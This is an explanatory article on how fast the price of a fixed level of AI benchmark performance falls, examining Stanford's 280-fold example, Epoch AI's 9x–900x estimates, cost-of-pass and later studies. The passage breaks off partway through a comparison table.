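# Measuring how fast the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls, and forecasting from it

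## What a price at fixed capability measures, and the 280-fold example

The price of a fixed level of AI performance is the least a buyer must pay, at a given date, for a language model that reaches a chosen score on a chosen test. Researchers hold the score constant and use the fall in this price to measure how quickly an existing AI ability becomes affordable. Published estimates of the fall range from less than tenfold to 900-fold a year. Much of the spread comes from seemingly minor choices about the test, the score, the dates and what counts as the price.

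### Tokens, prices and scores

Inference is the running of a trained model, as opposed to the training that produced it. Every answer a model gives uses computing power, and providers charge for it by the token, the unit of text, often part of a word, in which models read and write. They usually quote dollars per million tokens, with one price for input (the text a customer sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model writes back). Analysts who want a single figure blend the two. The common recipe comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and tracks their prices, and it gives input three times the weight of output:

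blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

Input at $30 and output at $60 blend to $37.50. Customers pay more than that if they send short questions and get long answers, and less if they send long documents and get one-line summaries.

The score comes from a benchmark, a standardised test for AI models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge across dozens of academic and professional subjects. GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level multiple-choice science questions designed to be hard to answer with a quick web search. The threshold is the score a model must match or exceed to count.

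### Why the price of the best model answers a different question

The list price of the best model on the market is simpler to track, but it is misleading. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains that newer models may cost more but also perform much better, so comparing their prices with those of older models hides the gain in performance per dollar.

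In the dataset that Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, published with *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (March 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at $30, and according to Stanford HAI it beat GPT-4 on nearly all the usual benchmarks. A buyer who always chose the best model would have seen the price fall by a fifth. On the same day, Anthropic also released a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, at $0.50. It matched GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a modest result given that guessing among the four options gets about 25%. For a buyer content with that score, the price had fallen 75-fold. On MMLU, however, the cheapest model at GPT-4's level still cost $15, so the price of "GPT-4 level" performance depends on the test used to define it.

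A price per token also does not hold the model's capability constant. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a single token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. A tenfold drop over roughly three years is a little over 2x a year, which is much slower than the rates at fixed capability but consistent with them.

A price also differs from what it costs the provider to run the model. The provider may charge more than it spends on chips and electricity, or less if it is selling at a loss to win customers. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* divides the computing bills of OpenAI and Anthropic into inference and research, and a company that hopes to break even has to recover both from its customers. A price can therefore fall because models became more efficient, because hardware did, or because competition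 reduced the margin. Epoch AI did not model these causes. Its researchers say thinner margins may explain some of the drop, but they found no clear evidence of this. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes the falling prices as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency.

Price is the right measure for questions about who can afford an ability, because it is what buyers pay. It is only a proxy for technical progress, because a provider can also lower its price by cutting its margin, though only until the margin is gone.

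### The measure stated exactly

Write s_m(x) for the score that model m reaches when a user spends x on it. The price of a score S at date t is then

P(S, t) = the minimum, over all models m on sale at t, of inf { x : s_m(x) ≥ S }

where "inf" (infimum) means, in effect, the smallest expenditure that suffices. For each model, find the least spending that lifts its score to S, then take the cheapest model.

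If no model on sale can reach S, the price does not exist. In 2022, for example, GPT-4's 86% on MMLU had no price because nobody sold a model that could reach it. The measure describes how an ability spreads after somebody has built it, and does not help predict when the next ability will arrive. *Cost-of-Pass* (Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues, 2025) fills the gap in prices by including qualified human experts along with models when finding the cheapest way to get a correct answer, so a problem no model can solve is priced at what the expert would charge.

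Studies of list prices simplify the formula. They give each model one score and one price per token, and P becomes the lowest price among the models that score at or above the threshold. This leaves out how many tokens each model uses, which is included only in the cost per task (tokens multiplied by their prices).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls the general quantity "expenditure at fixed score". Tom Cunningham's survey for METR, *Metrics of Agent Ability* (July 2026), compares it with "score at fixed expenditure". Most evaluations report the latter, giving every model the same budget and comparing the scores.

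| Spent per task | Score of older model | Score of newer model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 30% | 50% |
| $1 | 50% | 65% |
| $10 | 55% | 80% |
| $100 | 55% | 85% |

At a budget of $1, the newer model scores 15 percentage points higher than the older one. At a score of 50%, it costs a tenth as much, $0.10 instead of $1. Neither comparison can be derived from the other without the rest of the table. At a score of 80%, the newer model costs $10 and the older one cannot reach that score at any price, so there is no price ratio.

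A single reduction factor would describe progress at every score if each generation of models did exactly what the previous one did for a constant fraction of the money. Cunningham sees some reason to doubt this. Newer models seem to make their largest difference at high expenditure, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached on any budget. A price at fixed capability measures the savings on old abilities but not this part of the improvement.

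### The 280-fold fall, annualised

For its example, Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index set the threshold at 64.8% on MMLU, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. That level of performance cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024, with Google's small model Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B. The price fell by a factor of about 286, which the report describes as a "more than 280-fold reduction". The Google model was also better than GPT-3.5, since Epoch lists its score as 75%.

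To compare this with other estimates one needs the annual reduction factor, the number by which the price is divided each year. Falls in price compound, so the calculation takes a root:

annual reduction factor = (old price / new price)^(1 / years elapsed)

Dividing 280 by 1.84 years gives 152x a year, which badly overstates the rate. A price that fell 152-fold each year would drop more than 10,000-fold over the period.

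The elapsed time used to calculate the annual rate is unreliable. The report gives it as "approximately 1.5 years" and Stanford HAI's web summary as "approximately 18 months", which makes the 280-fold fall equal to 43x a year. But the dates in Epoch AI's table, 30 November 2022 and 3 October 2024, are 22 months apart, which lowers the rate to 21x a year. The shorter interval may have been counted from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper successor that OpenAI put on sale in March 2023, about 19 months before the end date.

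Other start and end points, all from the same price table, move the answer just as much.

| Start | End | Fall | Years | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, $20, November 2022 | $0.07, October 2024, with the interval as Stanford HAI states it | 280x | 1.5 | 43x |
| GPT-3.5, $20, November 2022 | $0.07, October 2024, with the dates in Epoch's table | 280x | 1.84 | 21x |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, $2, March 2023 | $0.07, October 2024 | 29x | 1.58 | 8x |
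| GPT-3.5, $20, November 2022 | $0.13, May 2024 | 154x | 1.44 | 33x |
| GPT-3.5, $20, November 2022 | still $0.07, February 2025 | 280x | 2.18 | 13x |

The choice of start date distorts the measured rate most. The price fell from $20 to $2 in the first 96 days, with the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A series that includes this period falls by 21x a year, while one that begins just after it falls by 8x. Either choice is defensible. Customers did pay the $20 price, but it was for a model near the frontier (the best performance then available), and Stanford HAI notes that such models carry a premium. A series that starts at a frontier launch counts the loss of that premium as part of the trend, although a given level of performance can lose it only once.

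The choice of threshold can also change the starting point unintentionally. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68.0% on MMLU, so setting the threshold at 68% instead of 64.8% would exclude GPT-3.5 and start the series at $2. That difference of about three points changes the result from 21x to 8x, and benchmark scores are not reliable enough to justify so large a change. Stanford HAI points out that Google reported an MMLU score for Gemini Ultra using a prompting technique that other developers had not used, and that models sometimes encounter test questions in their training data. If a cheap model passes the threshold because it has seen the questions, the measured price falls faster than the price of the ability.

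The end date matters because prices at a fixed score fall in steps, staying flat until a provider sets a new low. No model in Epoch's data undercut the $0.07 model between October 2024 and the table's last entry in February 2025, so an analyst who measured on that later date would have reported 13x a year. Most published examples end on the day of a record low, which gives a higher rate than any later date before the next drop. Rounding the price to $0.07 matters much less, since anything from $0.065 to $0.075 gives between 21x and 22x a year.

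A second example in the same passage of the AI Index shows how much a wrong date can distort the rate. Stanford HAI reports that the price of scoring above 50% on GPQA Diamond fell from $15 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December 2024, when Microsoft released Phi 4. A 125-fold fall in seven months is a rate of nearly 3,800x a year. In Epoch AI's table, however, the $15 price is for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and the May 2024 price is $7.50, for GPT-4o. Using the November date lowers the rate to about 80x a year, which is still very fast but is based on only two data points.

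The 280-fold figure is an accurate comparison of two prices but a poor estimate of how fast prices fall. Anyone estimating that rate should also use the prices in between, and report how much the estimate changes with the capability threshold.

The AI Index is also not independent evidence for Epoch's finding that prices fall by 9 to 900 times per year depending on the task. The AI Index worked with Epoch on the analysis, took its prices from Epoch and Artificial Analysis, and repeats Epoch's finding. The 280-fold fall comes from one pair of rows in the table behind that range, so citing the two figures as corroboration counts the same dataset twice.

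The Stanford figure still in circulation describes the price in October 2024 of a score that the best models passed long ago. None of the fifteen top takeaways in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) updates it, and the contents of the research and development, technical and economy chapters list no section on inference prices. The research and development chapter carried the figure in 2025, but what it now lists under inference concerns energy use. The 2026 edition also reports that the best models meet or exceed the human baseline on MMLU, the benchmark used for the figure.

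## How Epoch AI's 2025 analysis reached 9 to 900 times per year

The 280-fold figure is the ratio of two prices and doesn't use any prices in between. In its March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line to every new low in price for each of 21 combinations of benchmark and threshold. The price fell by a factor of 9 per year in the slowest trend and 900 in the fastest, with a median of 50.

### From prices and scores to a rate

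Epoch AI used scores from six benchmarks. Besides MMLU and GPQA Diamond, these were MATH-500 (maths problems), MATH level 5 (advanced maths problems), HumanEval (programming tasks) and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers and the votes determine each chatbot's Elo rating, as in chess. Most scores came from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI ran its own evaluations for MATH level 5 and for some gaps in GPQA Diamond, and filled the remaining gaps with figures from developers or the website Papers with Code.

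Artificial Analysis also supplied most of the prices. Those for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which account for 9 of the 36 distinct observations, come from Epoch AI's own records. The analysis uses the developer's price if the developer sells access to the model, and otherwise the median price across the companies that host it. Each price is the 3:1 blend of input and output prices. A later price cut counts as a new observation, dated to the day of the cut.

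Blending input and output prices probably makes the measured fall faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, found input prices falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so a user who pays mainly for long answers sees a slower decline. Current blended prices from the same supplier, Artificial Analysis, can't be used to extend the series because its *Benchmarking Methodology* now uses a blend of seven parts cached input (text the provider has already processed), two parts new input and one part output.

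With prices and scores in hand, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take the models tested on a benchmark in order of release. Whenever one beats every earlier score, its score becomes a threshold.
2. For each threshold, go through the models again in the same order. Keep a model if it scores at or above the threshold and costs less than every earlier model that did. These are the price records.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the record prices against their dates: ln(price) = a − b × years. The annual reduction factor is e^b.
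4. Report the result only if the line rests on at least four price records.

The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price rather than to the price in dollars because this gave a much lower Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that falls with closer fit and rises with complexity. Step 2 admits only lower prices, so every trend slopes downwards, and the regression can estimate how fast a price fell but can't test whether it fell.

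### GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond

The best-known trend starts from GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond and has six price records.

| Model | Date | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
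| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The fitted line falls from $53.03 to $0.08 in 1.75 years:

(53.03 / 0.08)^(1 / 1.75) ≈ 41

Epoch AI rounds this to 40x a year. Using only the first and last actual prices would give 27x. The line is steeper because the price dropped 46-fold, from $6 to $0.13, in the eleven weeks between late February and early May 2024. Over the following seven months, the price fell by only one cent. The 40x figure summarizes a decline that was far from steady. Running the same procedure in May 2024, before Phi 4, would have given 76x.

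A score of 33% is also low by human standards. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, PhD experts reach 65% on these questions and skilled non-experts with web access reach 34%, so "GPT-4's level" here is roughly that of the non-experts.

### Where 9x and 900x come from

The fitted prices in the dataset give a rate of decline for each of the 21 trends. When the rates are grouped by the model that set the threshold, they rise with each newer generation of model.

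| Model that set the threshold | Number of trends | Length of each series | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 1.3–2.9 years | 9x–18x |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 1.4–1.9 years | 16x–76x |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 0.9–1.3 years | 36x–250x |
| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.6–0.7 years | 180x–880x |

The trends of 9x per year are for the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU and HumanEval. The price of matching it in Chatbot Arena fell by just under 10x per year. In the GPT-3.5 series behind the 280-fold figure, the price fell by 16x per year according to the fitted line, or 21x if calculated from the end points alone.

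The 900x figure appears to be the yearly price decline for GPT-4o's level of performance on GPQA Diamond, which the table lists as about 880x. It is based on four prices: $7.50 in May 2024, $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December. No price in the dataset fell 900-fold within a year. This one fell 63-fold over seven months, and the yearly figure assumes that it would have kept falling at the same rate for another five.

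The next-fastest trends, at about 700x per year, are at GPT-4o's level on the two maths benchmarks. They use the same four models and the same four prices, so they amount to one observation. Similar overlap occurs throughout the analysis, and only 36 of the 119 price records in the 21 trends are distinct. Microsoft's Phi 4 is the last point in nine trends, including the fastest three. The median of 50x is therefore based on far fewer than 21 independent measurements.

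Newer thresholds might show faster falls because prices fell faster in 2024, or because fitting a line to a short series exaggerates the rate. To check, Epoch AI removed the records from before January 2024 and refitted the lines. The median rate rose from 50x to 200x per year, and rates rose overall even at performance levels that models had reached before 2024. Epoch AI took this as a sign that price falls had recently accelerated across benchmarks. It also warned that because the fastest drops had all come in the year before the analysis, it was "less clear that those will persist".

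The warning deserves more weight than the 200x figure. Cutting off the early records also shortens the older series, so the test cannot fully separate a faster price decline from the effect of measuring over a shorter period. At the cheap end, the decline had also already slowed. The lowest price for GPT-3.5's level on MMLU only roughly halved between May 2024 and the end of the data in February 2025. A single wave of small, cheap models in 2024 would produce much the same numbers as a lasting acceleration.

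### How much weight the rates can bear

Four data points is a low minimum for a regression. The trend for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond has six, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval calculated from the prices in the table runs from about 2x to 800x a year, nearly as wide as the published range across all tasks. The interval for the 900x trend is so wide that it includes the possibility that the price didn't fall at all. The slow trends are more certain. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU, the interval is 4x to 22x. These intervals are only a rough guide because they treat the points as independent, which price records are not. Much of the apparent difference between tasks could be noise, and the low end of the range is much more certain than the high end. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, later fitted their trends to almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

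The measured rate also depends on the starting model. Each series begins with a record-setter, so it includes the one-off loss of the launch premium. Epoch AI avoided picking a convenient start by using every record-setter and reporting the range, which is better than a single example. But small differences between starting models produce very large differences in the rate. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 Turbo scored 50%, GPT-4o 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%. The trends at those three levels are price falls of 46x, 880x and about 250x per year.

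Three points is also about the size of the measurement error. Epoch AI compared 33 GPQA Diamond evaluations that it and Artificial Analysis had both run, and the two scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. The average signed difference was 0.1, so neither organization's scores were consistently higher. Epoch AI considered the 2.9-point gap normal given a standard error of around 3 points.

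The fastest trend, however, depends on Phi 4's score of 53%, which is exactly the threshold. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions. If Phi 4 had scored 52%, it would have been excluded. The next price records would then have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the rate would have been about 150x per year instead of 880x.

Noise can also push the measured price down even when testers are unbiased on average. The procedure looks for the cheapest model above the line, and the more cheap models there are, the likelier it is that one of them gets over the line by luck. (Luck works in the other direction too, since the thresholds themselves are record scores.)

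Differences caused by test settings can be larger still. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. In the HumanEval data, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 71% and GPT-4 only 67%, perhaps because the scores come from different testers. The price of "GPT-4 level" programming therefore falls from $37.50 to $3.25 within three months, because GPT-3.5 Turbo counts as reaching that level, though few programmers would have considered it GPT-4's equal.

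GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond is an assumption. Epoch AI had no result for the March 2023 version, so it used the score of the June version, which performed similarly on many other benchmarks. The assumption has little effect on the rate, since Claude 3 Haiku only just reaches 33% and leaving it out of the fit still gives about 41x. A true score a few points lower could matter more if cheaper models reached it at earlier dates.

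Missing models are another possible source of error. The researchers argue that the cheapest model at a given performance level is likely to be well known, and so unlikely to be missing from their dataset. That is plausible for the long series, but in a series of four points, one model can change the estimated rate severalfold, as Phi 4 does.

A more serious worry is that cheap models may do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may accidentally train on test questions or use their knowledge of a benchmark to guide training. It says the second practice seems to have become more common since 2024, when the fastest price falls begin. The dataset's Chatbot Arena ratings allow a partial check, because they come from human judges and there is no fixed answer key to memorise. Phi 4, which sets the price of GPT-4o-level performance in science and maths,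 matches or beats GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and both maths tests, but its Arena rating is below even that of the older GPT-4 Turbo. However, prices do not fall more slowly in the Arena data overall. At GPT-4's level they fall by 76x a year, faster than on GPQA Diamond. Overfitting may well inflate the extreme figures, but it cannot be the main reason that prices fell.

Later work suggests that leaked test questions can have a large effect on the measured price decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from thousands of benchmark scores and flagged six benchmarks whose results looked as if test questions had leaked into training data. Dropping them barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the measured price decline from 2.1x to 1.4x a year under one statistical treatment. Under the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance, the reduction was smaller and could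 have been zero. The index runs from January 2025 to July 2026, after almost all of Epoch AI's data, and its rates are much lower than Epoch AI's. It covers all models on sale, not just the cheapest, but even the lowest price above a fixed capability level fell by only 1.6x to 2.3x a year over the same months. Zhu notes that the earlier studies used different periods and thresholds.

Shrinking profit margins, which Epoch AI did not model, may explain some of the fastest trends. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition accounts for much of the 100x to 1,000x price declines, because open-weight model prices fell more slowly.

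Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models because they generate far more tokens than other models, which would make comparing them on price per token misleading. This is sensible for a study of token prices, but the results don't cover the cost of any score that only reasoning models could reach.

Non-reasoning models also differ in how many tokens they generate, so the researchers checked whether this affected the results. For six trends, they used token counts from Epoch AI's own evaluations to calculate the cost of running the whole benchmark, which had fallen at a similar rate to the price per token. The largest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the evaluation cost fell by 200x a year and the price per token by 400x. The published price records give about 250x there, so the check presumably used a somewhat different set of models. Over the roughly seven and a half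 months of that series, the twofold gap in annual rates amounts to only a 1.5-fold difference in the total decline. The check supports using price per token for the models it covered, none of which were reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the 2025 analysis less than ideal evidence for the cost of reaching a given capability, because the analysis omits reasoning models and tasks where longer outputs are worth paying for, and is probably "unusually vulnerable" to contamination and to developers optimising for benchmarks. The 2026 article's own rough estimate is that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

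## Why counting the cost of a whole task changes the estimate

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the buyer pays for every token of it. The price of an answer can therefore rise even as the price per token falls. The table compares two hypothetical models, counting only the tokens they write.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $2 |
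| Tokens per answer | 500 | 10,000 |
| Cost per answer | $0.005 | $0.02 |
| Chance of success, easy question | 95% | 98% |
| Chance of success, hard question | 10% | 80% |
| Cost per correct answer, easy question | $0.0053 | $0.0204 |
| Cost per correct answer, hard question | $0.05 | $0.025 |

Model B's tokens cost a fifth as much as Model A's, but each of its answers costs four times as much. This makes B poor value on the easy question. On the hard question, A needs ten attempts on average to produce a correct answer and B needs little more than one, so a correct answer from B costs half as much.

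### Cost-of-pass and the expert's fee

The last two rows show what Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, call the cost-of-pass:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance that the attempt succeeds

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability R needs 1/R attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is the expected spending per correct answer. It is infinite for a model that never succeeds. The formula assumes the buyer can recognise a correct answer at no cost and then stop. This assumption is reasonable for a maths problem with a known solution, but less so for a legal memo, where somebody has to read every attempt.

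Erol and colleagues priced ten models this way, each with a human expert as the fallback wherever the expert was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model GPT-4o mini cost $0.000054 per problem and the reasoning model o1 cost $0.019, about 350 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, o1 was cheaper, at $8.07 per question compared with $25.38 for GPT-4o mini. Most of that $25.38 must be the expert's fee for answering the questions that the model gets wrong, because GPT-4o mini itself costs less than $1 per million tokens.

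The expert's fee also affects the rates of decline. For models released between May 2024 and February 2025, Erol and colleagues tracked the lowest cost of solving each problem, averaged over the benchmark, and fitted an exponential curve that falls towards a floor. The part of the cost above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition for American school students. Gundlach and colleagues convert these halving times to 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold falls a year. The data cover only about nine months, in which the part above the floor fell roughly 11-fold on MATH-500.

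Neither rate holds a score constant. When a new model solves a problem that no other model could solve, the cost of that problem drops from the expert's fee to the much smaller charge for using the model. The average therefore falls even if no existing ability has become cheaper. The AIME rate probably reflects mainly how quickly models became able to replace the expert.

Reasoning models account for most of this on hard maths. Without them, the final cost in the study would have been about five times as high on AIME 2024 and four times as high on MATH-500, but no different on two-digit addition. An analysis of token prices that excludes reasoning models, as Epoch AI's did in 2025, can therefore describe tasks like two-digit addition much better than hard maths.

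### The price of running a benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running a whole benchmark at a fixed score. From archived Artificial Analysis pages, they took the lowest price any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs, including reasoning tokens. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the maths competition) and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software projects. Each change in a model's price counted as a new observation, so the GPQA Diamond sample has 138 prices for 93 models. The SWE-bench sample has only 21 prices for 19 models.

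The regression is

log(cost of benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

where logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y)). This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a gain from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₁ captures how much more a better score costs at a given date, and β₂ captures how the cost of a given score changes over time. With time in years, the annual reduction factor is e^(−β₂). The method uses models at every score to estimate one rate, and so assumes that the rate is the same at every score.

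The main results come from models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Pareto models | 90% interval | All models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x–11.5x | 3.8x | 2.1x–6.8x |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x–25.9x | 7.0x | 3.7x–13.2x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x–32x | 1.6x | 0.4x–6.9x |

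The SWE-bench interval, based on 13 observations, includes factors below 1, which mean a rising price, so the result is compatible with no progress. The other intervals are probably too narrow because the regression treats repeated prices for the same model as independent.

Gundlach and colleagues think that prices fall more slowly across all models because many developers aim for other things, such as speed. The restriction also creates part of the difference. It discards a model whenever an earlier one was both better and cheaper, so it rarely discards the earliest models, which have few predecessors. The restricted rate is still more relevant to a buyer who shops around.

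Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why these rates are so much lower than most of Epoch AI's: they count tokens, their data begin after what may have been an unusually fast early phase, and they fit almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Counting tokens made little difference when Epoch AI checked it on non-reasoning models, so it matters mainly because it allows reasoning models to be included. The early phase is a less convincing explanation, because Epoch AI's rates rose when it left out the records from before 2024, which means prices in its dataset fell more slowly in the early months. The more important difference in timing may be that Gundlach and colleagues' data include most of 2025. Larger samples help explain why no rate comes near 900x, which was based on four prices.

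The pooled regression also hides large differences between scores. When Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA Diamond results into score bands and followed the cheapest models in each, the cost fell 31x a year in the highest band and only 1.7x in the lowest. They suggest that stronger models may have gained more from distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) or from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Another possibility is that models had only recently reached the highest scores, so launch premiums still had far to fall.

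### Newly reached scores get cheaper fastest

Epoch AI's later work supports the second explanation. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. According to Zhu, the method uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches each score. This is close to the exact definition of a price at fixed capability, because it allows a model's score to depend on how much the user spends.

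The cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. After four quarters, 0.53⁴ or about 8% of the original cost remains, a 13x reduction per year. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the study in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, giving annual reductions of 7x to 10x for games and 16x to 19x for maths. They add that coarser evidence extends the overall trend back to November 2021.

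The rate depends strongly on how long ago a model first reached the score. Costs fall by 66% per quarter (75x a year) at first, and by 32% per quarter (4.7x a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The same pattern would explain some of the spread in Epoch AI's 2025 results, where the shortest series, at the newest thresholds, had the fastest falls. The 13x figure is therefore an average over scores of different ages, and a sample with more newly reached scores would give a higher number.

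The price drop in the summary's main example is much faster than average. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025 and that it could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. The starting model must be o3-mini, the smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released that day, since Epoch AI's own release table dates o3 to 16 April 2025. If the rate of decline slows smoothly from 75x to 4.7x a year over two years, the price of a typical score would fall roughly 100-fold in its first 18 months.

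According to Roodman and Bye, the price of AI performance has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. It has also fallen 54 times faster than the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973. These multiples must compare exponential rates, since dividing AI's 13x annual price decline by 18 would imply that batteries became more expensive. On that reading, computing prices fall by about 1.5x a year and battery prices by about 13%.

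The comparison covers AI's first five commercial years but a century of electricity. A kilowatt-hour is also the same product throughout, whereas a benchmark score is only a stand-in for the work buyers want done. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy, both for what AI costs in the market and for comparisons with other technologies. They consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact.

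Zhu measured the quality-adjusted price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. Depending on the method, the central estimates ranged from a 1.8x fall to a 2.2x rise per year, and every interval included no change. This is weak evidence against the 13x figure because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's study.

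### Margins, chips and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues look at open-weight models to separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Among open-weight models on the Pareto frontier, the cost of a fixed score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 a year on the mock AIME.

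Gundlach and colleagues then remove hardware progress by multiplying the two rates by 0.7, because they assume that computing of a given performance becomes 30% cheaper each year. They attribute the remaining 3.2x and 3.3x to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation.

A newer hardware estimate hardly changes the result. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of newly purchased AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Multiplying by 0.7 is the same as dividing by about 1.43. Replacing 1.43 with Epoch AI's 1.49 lowers the algorithmic share only slightly, to about 3.1x. Across Epoch AI's interval, the share ranges from 2.8x to 3.4x.

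The regression is a larger source of uncertainty. After the original hardware adjustment, the 90% interval for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5x to 6.8x. The result also depends on including only Pareto models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell by only 1.2x a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. This is probably because the wider sample contains many models whose developers were not trying to minimise the cost of this test, rather than because algorithms got worse.

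Chip speed may also understate how much hardware contributes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that inference performance can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6x in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6x. If a similar gap applied to performance per dollar in Gundlach and colleagues' period, hardware would account for about 2.6x a year and algorithms for only about 1.7x. This calculation is crude because the capacity figures describe total growth over a different period.

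Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of 3x a year with another team's finding that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025, with hardware held constant. But that gain took two years, so it works out to about 1.8x a year, which also suggests a lower rate. Around 3x a year is a reasonable central estimate of algorithmic progress from the price data, but a figure below 2x would not be surprising.

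The assumption about open-weight models could be wrong in either direction. A constant profit margin would not affect the trend. But if hosting companies first earned high margins and later sold at a loss to win customers, the open-weight trend would overstate technical progress. The trend would also overstate progress if open-weight models were catching up with the frontier, because part of their improvement would come from adopting methods that others already used.

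The error is in the opposite direction if closed developers have found secret efficiencies. On the mock AIME, the cost of a fixed score fell by 11.7x a year across all Pareto models and by 4.7x among the open-weight ones. Gundlach and colleagues treat faster falls among closed models as a sign of shrinking margins. But margins alone could explain a 2.5-fold difference each year over the 19 months of data only if more than three quarters of the original price was profit. Secret technical gains or noise in the estimates could account for some of the difference. On GPQA Diamond, the two rates are much closer, at 5.3x and 4.6x.

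In an earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues suggested that cheap open-weight models may also have forced down the prices of later proprietary ones. If so, technical progress in open-weight models reduces the profit margins on proprietary models, and the effects of progress and shrinking margins on prices cannot be fully separated.

### The estimates compared

| Study | Unit | Period | Benchmarks | Annual reduction factor |
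|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | Series of 0.6–2.9 years, up to February 2025 | Six: knowledge, science, maths, programming, chat | 9x–900x, median 50x |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost per correct answer, with a human expert as fallback | May 2024–February 2025 | MATH-500; AIME 2024 | 24.5x; 3.23x |
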